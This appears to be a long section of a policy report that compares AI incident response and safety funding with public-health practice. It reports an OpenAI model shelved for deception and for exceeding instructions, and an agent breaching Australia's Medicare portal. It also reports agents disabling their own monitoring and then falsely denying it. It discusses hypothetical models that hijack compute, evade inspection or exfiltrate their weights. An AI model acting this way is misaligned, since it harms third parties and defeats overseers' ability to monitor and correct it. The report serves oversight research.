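Compulsory insurance could cover some of the gap. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers sometimes reduce harm by auditing their customers, setting safety standards and charging more for higher risks. But insurance can make companies careless, since the insurer pays for the damage. Some insurers have also underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to meet requirements on paper without becoming safer.

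Trout therefore proposes requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks from a few leading developers. A specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would have a reason to monitor all of them. The rules would stop a company from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but the problem it addresses is real.

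Release conditions can work before any damage occurs, which makes them more suitable for disasters that nobody could pay for. Their effect on risk compensation depends on what they limit. Suppose a regulator lets a company release any model with less than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. A company that improves its safeguards can then release a more capable model that brings the risk back to just under 1%. The rule keeps the risk below 1%, but further safety work may not reduce it.

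A limit on a model's capability or access works differently, because better safeguards don't entitle the company to go further. As with the limit of 3 in the earlier table, additional safety work reduces the risk once the company has reached the limit. But a fixed limit also blocks useful models that have become safe, so regulators would have to raise it from time to time. Companies would then push for increases whenever their safeguards improved, and some of the compensation would return through the higher limits.

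Either kind of condition would also have to apply to a company's competitors. In the race experiment, people were much more likely to cut corners after seeing an opponent do it, and a developer that follows a rule alone may soon be tempted to do the same. Regulators would need ways to detect violations, including inspections and incident reporting laws, because companies that cannot see what their rivals are doing have less reason to trust them to comply.

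## Whether AI failures are caught and corrected in time

Inspections and incident reports help only if someone can still correct the problems they reveal. Barak expects gradual progress in AI to expose small failures first, giving people chances to prevent large ones. Events in 2026 partly support him. Developers found serious faults in their models while the damage was still small, but OpenAI took nearly two months to notice the best-documented fault.

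### How reliable alignment was in late 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it was also willing to do more than people had asked without checking with them.

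Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. That makes the fault more serious, because a model that works alone for longer has more chances to exceed its instructions, with fewer people watching.

In this case, OpenAI's alignment training failed on one of its most advanced models, soon after a series of incidents had given the company strong reason to get it right. Its testing worked fairly well, catching the problem before customers had the model. But the tests can't show how many faults other models have hidden, because a model better at deception might have passed. The setback didn't last long. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter reported that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

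Outsiders have looked more closely at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In August, Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of three catastrophic threats. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists them as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

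Three METR researchers agreed with Anthropic, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), that the risk was low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

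The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The protection that comes from AI models' limited capabilities weakens as they improve. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used much more private data to assess whether Anthropic's models could dangerously speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

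Outside review is also slow compared with AI development. METR's two verdicts appeared 97 and 113 days after 15 July. In September alone, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna.

Nobody can yet give a failure rate for alignment, as we can for the measles vaccine (3%). Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training to improve safety after the year's incidents, so they evidently did not think their existing methods were good enough.

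### Ninety-two days in Australia

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health body. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

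| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials know | 92 |

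OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The government then took nine days to pass the news to its senior officials. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours.

The known damage was small. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or personal information. The full extent was less clear, as *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported in September that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

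The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Services Australia strengthened the portal's security while it investigated. The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and now has more reason to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Barak's prediction held in this case, since a small failure led people to prepare for larger ones. But they could do this only because the breach did not get worse during the 12 weeks when nobody in Australia knew about it.

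### What the published cases leave out

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These cases are the closest thing AI has to public health records of infections, but they are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI chose what to publish and nobody outside the company knows how many cases it missed. A developer that searched less carefully would have fewer cases to report and might look safer, just as a city that tests fewer people finds fewer infections.

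Finding such cases is difficult because they are rare. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Suppose a company has a billion runs to check, and 20 of them contain a serious incident. A monitor catches all 20 but also wrongly flags one harmless run in 100,000. It then raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 500 is real. Checking every alarm at 15 minutes each would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

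A stricter monitor would raise fewer false alarms but might miss some of the 20. Health services have an easier task in this respect, because a death from overdose is hard to overlook and a laboratory test can confirm which drug caused it.

### What a response consists of

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes that AI developers plan for dangerous models the way companies plan for cyberattacks. In the paper's four-stage plan, a developer first decides which events will trigger a response and who can order it. The developer then monitors its models, restricts or withdraws any that become dangerous, and restores service only after finding and fixing the cause.

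Withdrawal is the last resort. A developer that hosts its own model can choose among several restrictions:

- It can block particular users, or everyone except a list of approved customers.
- It can limit how many requests people send, which slows down any misuse.
- It can remove abilities, for example by filtering dangerous answers or stopping the model from setting its own sub-goals.
- It can forbid certain uses, such as high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from the web and other tools.
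- It can shut the model down, temporarily or for good.

Stopping one incident does not fix its cause. If someone has used a model to design a dangerous virus, the developer can close the account immediately, but that is too late if the design is already circulating. Restricting the model for other users could still prevent a second design while the developer works on a permanent fix.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the plan with an invented incident. A user asks a model to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the model secretly replaces other customers' requests with pieces of its own work. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of requests get irrelevant answers. This exceeds the developer's 3% limit on unsatisfactory answers, which automatically stops service for all but essential customers. By five o'clock the night staff have worked out that something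 has tampered with the requests. The chief executive is asleep, but the plan lets the team leader shut down the model without asking.

That response took about four hours, while OpenAI took weeks just to notice the Medicare breach. The main difference is that the invented failure annoyed paying customers, who complained, while the real one affected only people outside the company, who did not know about it. A developer that relies on complaints will tend to miss failures that harm strangers.

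Some failures happen too fast for people to stop, even with good overnight staffing. In 2012 a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, an American financial firm, cost it $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend automatic triggers where people would be too slow, and human judgment for problems nobody anticipated. They also suggest giving more people the power to stop a system, much as any worker on Toyota's production line could halt the work by pulling a cord.

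Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applies similar ideas to models that the company uses internally. Some of its monitoring examines what a model has already done, while other measures block actions beforehand, for example by confining the model to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and the distinction affects which kind of measure is useful. Staff can usually remove a flaw that an agent inserted into a program, even if they find it a day later, but they can't undo the copying if an agent has sent its own weights to a computer outside the company.

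O'Brien and colleagues accept that their plan depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Once people can download or steal the model, the plan's restrictions are mostly unenforceable, and the only defences left are those outside the model, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

### Why companies hesitate

Withdrawing a model interrupts every product that customers have built on it. Those customers may leave for a competitor or sue, and at a hospital or power company the interruption could be dangerous. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone depended on either. GPT-6.1 Astra was also comparatively easy to give up because no customer was using it yet. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to act as models become part of more businesses.

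Competition also discourages developers from withdrawing a model. A developer that acts alone may lose business to a less careful rival. It may also expect a freely available model to reach the same ability soon, in which case the withdrawal would achieve little.

Companies also have to decide before they know how serious the danger is. Suppose that suspending a model costs $20 million and that leaving a truly dangerous one running causes $2 billion in damage. Suspension is worth it whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds

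20 million / 2 billion = 1%

At that 1% threshold, as many as 99 out of 100 suspensions will prove unnecessary. After several of these, managers may demand stronger evidence. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own threshold is 10%, so it will wait much longer to suspend than everyone else would like.

Preparation can make suspension cheaper. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to reserve the right to withdraw a model in their contracts and to agree with important customers on a substitute, such as an older model or human staff. If that halves the cost of suspension in the example, the threshold for acting falls from 1% to 0.5%. They also suggest that developers could pool their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, so that a company forced to withdraw a model would not bear the whole cost.

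Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that people who expect to be held responsible take fewer risks but have more reason to hide their mistakes. OpenAI angered a prime minister over a breach that might have stayed secret if the company had said nothing. Other developers may conclude that they should report breaches sooner, or that they should look less hard for them.

### What the reporting laws would change

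Two American states have passed laws requiring large AI developers to report some safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

If similar deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach, starting on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August under the 15-day rule or by 15 August under the 72-hour rule. That is 14 or 26 days earlier than it did. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach.

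The laws might not have covered this breach, because it involved no known loss of patient data and so may not have been serious enough to count as critical. The reports also go to state authorities, who would still have had to tell Australia. A deadline is most useful when combined with a duty to monitor, since otherwise the easiest way to comply is to discover very little.

### How quickly the damage grows

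Whether a delay of 83 days matters depends on what happens in the meantime. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort catastrophes into three classes by how they reach a global scale. A large risk does enormous damage before anyone can react. A leverage risk starts small but grows in one or a few big steps, often through a system that concentrates power. A cascading risk grows in many smaller steps. They apply these classes to threats of human extinction, but the classes are also useful for smaller failures.

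| Class | An example from outside AI | An AI failure that would fit | Chance to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | An asteroid strike | Models across the world act against people at the same moment | Almost none after it starts |
| Leverage | A false alarm that starts a nuclear war | An agent with control of a power grid shuts it down | Few chances, at points people can identify in advance |
| Cascading | An epidemic | A model copies itself from one computer to another | Many chances, if people notice early |

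A developer that hosts its model can respond to a failure by stopping every copy with one decision, which no health department can do with a virus. The developer loses this advantage if the model's weights leak.

A cascading failure leaves the most time, but delay is expensive if the damage keeps doubling. If it doubles every T days, a delay of t days multiplies it by

2^(t/T)

The table applies this to the two legal deadlines and to the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email.

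| Damage doubles every | 3-day delay | 15-day delay | 83-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 6.8 times |
| 14 days | 1.2 times | 2.1 times | 61 times |
| 7 days | 1.3 times | 4.4 times | 3,700 times |

If the damage grows slowly, the difference between California's 15-day deadline and New York's 3-day deadline is minor. If it doubles every week, the damage is more than three times as great after 15 days as after 3, and a response after 83 days is probably too late to help.

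Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three conditions that make a cascading risk harder to stop. People may not recognise the danger, it may spread too fast, or it may prevent them from cooperating. HIV met the first condition because it spreads for years before the people infected fall ill. It was already common among drug users in Amsterdam when researchers first tested them. Public health has also recognised a danger late, and many people died.

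AI incidents could meet all three conditions. The Medicare breach went unrecognised, Knight Capital's losses came too fast, and competing companies are reluctant to share information about their failures. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend early detection, a short gap between detection and response, and plans that will still work during the emergency. They warn, for example, against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer. Similarly, a developer should be able to shut a model down without that model's help.

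### A model that works against the response

A capable AI model could read the response plan and act to prevent it from working. Viruses and drug markets also change in ways that defeat health programmes, but not deliberately. A virus can evolve resistance to a medicine without any knowledge of the health department's plans. Fentanyl made overdose programmes less effective when it spread into other drugs, but the dealers who sold it were trying to make money.

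Some agents have already interfered with their own supervision. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent that removes an obstacle to finishing its task is less alarming than one that plots to escape, but the result for the monitoring team is much the same, because they can no longer see what the agent is doing.

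Strategic behaviour would also undermine the kind of statistics that public health programmes use to find and correct their mistakes. Suppose a model runs a million times and does something harmful in one run out of 1,000. If staff inspect a random 2% of the runs, they should see about 20 harmful cases. But if the model can tell which runs are being inspected and behaves well in those, staff will see none and may conclude that it is safe. Inspecting 10% of the runs wouldn't help, because the model would behave well in those too.

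Anthropic expresses less confidence about failures of this kind. It considers its measures "likely" to limit catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive. It thinks such misalignment is very unlikely in its current models, but acknowledges that they may recognise tests more often than it believes. This assessment offers little reassurance, since Jurkovic and colleagues doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

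A model doesn't have to be superhuman to hide one action from one monitor. Defeating an entire response would be much harder, because the model would have to deceive or disable monitors, staff, other companies and eventually governments. The agents that OpenAI described did not manage this, and the company found out. Their behaviour is evidence that monitoring needs protection from the models it covers, but not that current models could resist a determined effort to shut them down.

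### Which AI harms the health evidence fits

Overdoses and infections are terrible for the people involved, but each one affects a small share of the population, and health services count them. A city can therefore survive a programme's early failures and learn from them, as Amsterdam did when it raised its methadone doses.

Many AI harms are similar. Fraud, deleted files, leaked data and faulty code happen often, affect a limited number of people or companies, and leave victims who can report them. Researchers could compare firms that adopt a safeguard with firms that don't, much as the HEALing study compared communities. For these harms, the health evidence supports combining prevention with harm reduction, and it suggests checking that each measure reaches the people at risk and is strong enough to work. The Medicare breach is also in this group, although someone has to find such incidents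 before researchers can count them.

The evidence applies less well to a slower cascade, and only while people can still detect and interrupt it. HIV is the relevant comparison. Needle exchange and methadone reduced new infections, but they could not cure people who had caught the virus before anyone knew it was there.

For a sudden, irreversible or deliberately hidden catastrophe, the health evidence gives almost no guidance on how to respond. There is no series of such events to learn from, and their absence so far proves little. Suppose that developers have released 30 powerful models without a catastrophe, and that each release carried the same independent risk p. The highest risk that 30 safe releases leave reasonably plausible is given by

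(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 9.5%

Thirty successes can't rule out a failure risk of nearly one in ten per release. Ruling out a risk above 0.1% would take about 3,000 successes in a row, and that assumes the models stay equally dangerous throughout, which they won't. If the first such failure is final, as Yudkowsky fears, nobody will be able to correct the estimate afterward.

Nuclear power and financial markets are better models for these cases. Both use automatic shutdowns that act before anyone has diagnosed the fault, because waiting for good statistics would allow too much harm. AI developers and their customers can also keep some failures out of this group by limiting what agents control. If an agent exceeds its instructions in a statistics portal, people can repair the harm even if they find it late. The same mistake by an agent running a power grid could do most of its damage before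 anyone had read the first alert.

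## How AI safety effort is divided now

Nobody publishes totals for the people and money that go to each of alignment research, monitoring and outside defences. Partial counts of staff, grants and government programmes show that the field is growing fast, but not whether alignment or containment gets more.

### Counting people

The post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The post lists technical staff by organisation and gives each organisation a single category. Adding up the organisations that were still active in 2025 produces these totals:

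| Category | Full-time staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Testing of models | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of models trained through rewards | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Control and monitoring | 15 | 2% |
| Everything else | 45 | 7% |

"Control" here means getting useful work from models that may be misaligned without letting them do harm. Only control, monitoring and AI security are clearly containment, and 36 people work in them, or 6% of the total. But the three largest categories include work that serves both prevention and containment. If all 412 people in those categories were working on containment, its share would be 74%, so the true share could be almost anywhere between 6% and 74%.

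The staff numbers are also rough. For each organisation, the author made "an intuitive guess" based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The list counts all 40 of Anthropic's safety staff as interpretability researchers, although the company also monitors its own agents. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, while the list has 30. Another noticed that the new post had raised the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the true total might be one and a half to two times the current figure. The author replied that some of the increase came from a change in method, but accepted that the count could miss people at large companies who work on safety part of the time.

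Published research has a similar bias. Interpretability is the most common subject of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences, and control is rarely the subject. But much safety work appears in company reports and blog posts, so the laboratories may do more containment research than conference papers show.

### Following the money

Grants are easier to count because funders announce them. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, the largest charitable funder in the field, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026.

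Coefficient Giving counts biosecurity separately, at $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. Better air filters and disease surveillance would help against natural viruses as well as those designed with AI. Biosecurity made up about 15% of the two budgets combined in 2024 and 16% in 2025, even as both budgets doubled.

Two of the funder's recent grants have a clearer purpose. It gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Redwood Research, known for its work on control, will get more than $70 million over two years.

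The *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026) covers 11 funders and estimates that they gave about $550 million in total in 2025, with $1.8 billion expected in 2026. The estimates are based on public announcements and guesswork, and they count some money twice because funders give through one another. The bulletin puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million, about $50 million above the funder's own figure. It sorts the money by who gives it, so it can't show how much goes to alignment. Some of the money fits neither category. Jaan Tallinn, who finances one of the funds, wants to support off-switches and speed limits on AI development, which are closer to MIRI's proposals.

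The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has promised much larger sums. In March 2026, Taylor announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in medical research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". This includes the first part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience, which the foundation has not divided between the two.

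In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Zaremba gives a more specific figure of over $130 million for resilience grants that the foundation was finalising. The programme's four areas are biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. The last includes alignment research, so not all of the programme is containment, despite its name. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but he now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle".

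Britain funds prevention and harm reduction through separate programmes. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) reported in February that its Alignment Project had £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for protecting infrastructure and other systems that society depends on. These grants total at most £4 million, less than a sixth of the alignment fund. The comparison covers only grants labelled as AI work, so it leaves out hospitals, disease surveillance and cyber defence, which governments fund from other budgets.

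### What the labels hide

Company spending of this kind is hard to find. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to help the people who protect essential services from cyberattacks. The company announced it as security news, so a search for AI safety budgets could easily miss it. The commitment is also hard to value because it includes subsidised access to OpenAI's own models, which may cost the company much less to provide than it charges.

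In a rough calculation, alignment's share of funding depends heavily on whether Daybreak is included. The Alignment Project and the grant to Resolution total about $195 million for alignment. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants so far in 2026, its grant to Redwood and Britain's resilience grants total about $225 million for containment. Alignment's share of these sums is 46%, but including Daybreak reduces it to 14%. The sums cover different periods and leave out most of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit, so neither percentage is a good estimate of the real split.

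The categories also vary. In its list of ways to make AI safer, BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field, groups alignment, interpretability and control as ways to constrain dangerous AI, and biosecurity and cybersecurity as ways to withstand it. A budget that followed this list would combine alignment with much of what this report counts as containment.

The largest gap in the data concerns the AI companies, which don't publish what they spend on each kind of safety work. Their joint spending is a poor guide to their internal spending. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI back a shared research fund with several charities, and Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund's total at just over $10 million since late 2023.

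### How HIV planners divide a budget

Governments that plan HIV spending also have to compare very different programmes, but they have better data. Many use Optima HIV, a computer model of an epidemic linked to a program that searches for the most effective budget. Stuart, Grobicki and colleagues (2018), in *How should HIV resources be allocated?*, reviewed its use in 23 countries. Each study followed six steps:

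1. Divide the population into groups by age, sex and risk, and list the programmes that serve them.
2. Collect data on each group's size, infections and behaviour, and on what each programme costs and how many people it reaches.
3. Adjust the model until it reproduces the country's past epidemic.
4. Estimate cost functions, which relate spending on a programme to the number of people it reaches and the effect on them.
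5. Search for the division of the budget that comes closest to the government's targets.
6. Project the epidemic under the old budget and the new one.

Planners also have to make value judgments. *Optimizing HIV Spending Among Key Populations* (ten Brink, Bowring and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to five Latin American and Caribbean countries. It weighted avoiding a death five times as heavily as avoiding an infection. It also required that no one lose treatment and that every existing programme keep at least half its funding.

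HIV planners use "prevention" for anything that stops infections, including condoms, and the models don't include abstinence teaching. Treatment both keeps patients alive and makes them less likely to pass on the virus. The results therefore can't establish whether prevention or harm reduction should get more money, but they show what is needed to calculate a split.

In all five countries, the program moved money into treatment, mostly from condoms and HIV tests for the general population. Ten Brink and colleagues project that the shift would prevent 18% to 33% of new infections and 5% to 31% of deaths between 2025 and 2030, with no increase in total spending.

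They then repeated the calculation with treatment 25% cheaper, which may be closer to current prices. Colombia's best budget changed dramatically:

| Colombia | Original treatment price | Treatment 25% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | +$10.4 million (+10%) | Almost no change |
| Testing the general population | −$7.5 million (−50%) | −$7.5 million (−50%) |
| Services for men who have sex with men | −$0.8 million (−50%) | +$7.9 million (+517%) |
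| New infections avoided | 18% | 69% |
| Deaths avoided | 23% | 61% |

At the lower price, the same treatment budget pays for a third more patients. The money saved on general testing can then go to men who have sex with men, one of the groups with the most new infections. This one price change turned a 50% cut to these men's services into a sixfold increase. If AI safety funders had a similar model, a cheaper way to monitor agents might change the best alignment budget just as much.

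These gains are projections, and ten Brink and colleagues warn that they may be too high. Their comparison holds treatment spending fixed while the number of diagnosed people grows, which makes the old budget perform worse than a real government's budget would. Many of the cuts are also exactly 50%, the maximum allowed, so a different limit would have produced a different budget.

Results from the 23 earlier studies varied widely. In the 12 that aimed to reduce infections by 2020, the average projected reduction was 18%, but the middle half of the results were between 6% and 29%. The model showed no possible improvement for Argentina or Togo. Governments have still found the exercise useful, and Stuart and colleagues report that Sudan and Belarus moved their budgets towards the model's recommendations.

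### Which of these inputs exist for AI

| What the HIV model needs | Where planners get it | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each group at risk | Population estimates and surveys | Companies can count the models they host, but not copies of downloaded ones |
| Infection rate | Testing and national surveillance | No agreed test for misalignment |
| Current spending | National records of HIV spending | Grants and some government programmes, without company budgets |
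| Coverage | Programme records | The share of agents' work that a company monitors, which it could publish |
| Effect of extra spending | Studies and expert opinion | Mostly expert opinion |
| Target | Fewer infections and deaths | Fewer incidents, for harms common enough to count |

The two most serious gaps in knowledge are how often AI systems are misaligned and how much extra spending would help. METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so the rate of misalignment is uncertain even for one company. The split of 7 and 3 in the earlier worked example came from invented cost functions, and nobody has reliable ones to replace them.

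HIV planners have also worked with incomplete data. Stuart and colleagues say that information for cost functions was hard to obtain and most studies relied partly on expert opinion. But the experts could check their model against the country's past epidemic. There is no comparable way to check a guess about how much $100 million of alignment research reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

A company could estimate a cost function for monitoring. Suppose it plants 100 harmful acts among its agents' ordinary work and varies the number of staff who investigate alerts. Five people miss 40 of the acts, ten miss 25 and twenty miss 18, so the first doubling of staff prevents 15 misses and the second only 7. The company could compare these gains with what the same money achieves elsewhere. The estimate would be better than a guess, though less informative about a model that deliberately hides its behaviour.

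Two of the HIV findings are useful even without such numbers. In 14 of the 23 countries, many people had a diagnosis but no treatment, and in the model's best allocation, treating them came before paying for more tests. Similarly, a developer with a backlog of known faults probably gains little from a monitor that finds more of them. Stuart and colleagues also found that very small budgets are best spent on a few programmes, which is consistent with Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' view that defence in depth suits relatively large budgets.

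### Who can do what

AI safety has no planner like the one an HIV model assumes, who can move money from one programme to another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety measures by whether they act on the training data, the model, the system around it or the wider ecosystem. It also identifies who is best placed to solve the problems at each stage of managing risk.

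Developers control the training data and the model, so only they can align and monitor the models they host. They can do much less about a competitor's model or a stolen one. Governments can require audits and strengthen hospitals, power grids and disease surveillance against harm from anyone's model, though they can't retrain a company's model. Charities can pay for independent research and for defences that companies and governments neglect, but they have no power to compel anybody. Zaremba, for example, wants the OpenAI Foundation to concentrate its cybersecurity money on organisations that can't afford to protect themselves.

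In practice these roles overlap. The British government funds alignment research that any developer can use, and OpenAI is subsidising cyber defence for essential services. Both make sense. Companies may neglect research whose benefits they can't keep to themselves, and OpenAI has models that are good at finding software flaws.

A single global ratio would not show who is doing the work. Suppose the world spends $800 million on alignment and $200 million on containment. Developers might spend all of the $200 million on monitoring their own models, which would give hospitals no extra protection against anyone else's. Or governments might spend it all on hospitals, leaving nobody to monitor the developers' agents. The ratio is 80 to 20 in both cases, but the gaps are different, and so is the best use of the next million dollars.

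*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* takes a similar approach for individuals. Its author, who is married to Anthropic's president, recommends four kinds of work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and running a successful but careful AI company. Each should help even if the others go badly, so the author thinks most people can reasonably choose the one that suits them best. The argument is weaker for a large funder, whose choices affect how many jobs of each kind exist.

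Large funders are also short of people. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on expanding its impact, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, a funder that wants more containment research can't get it just by changing its budget. It may first have to train researchers or persuade a capable team to start an organisation, which can take longer than approving a grant.
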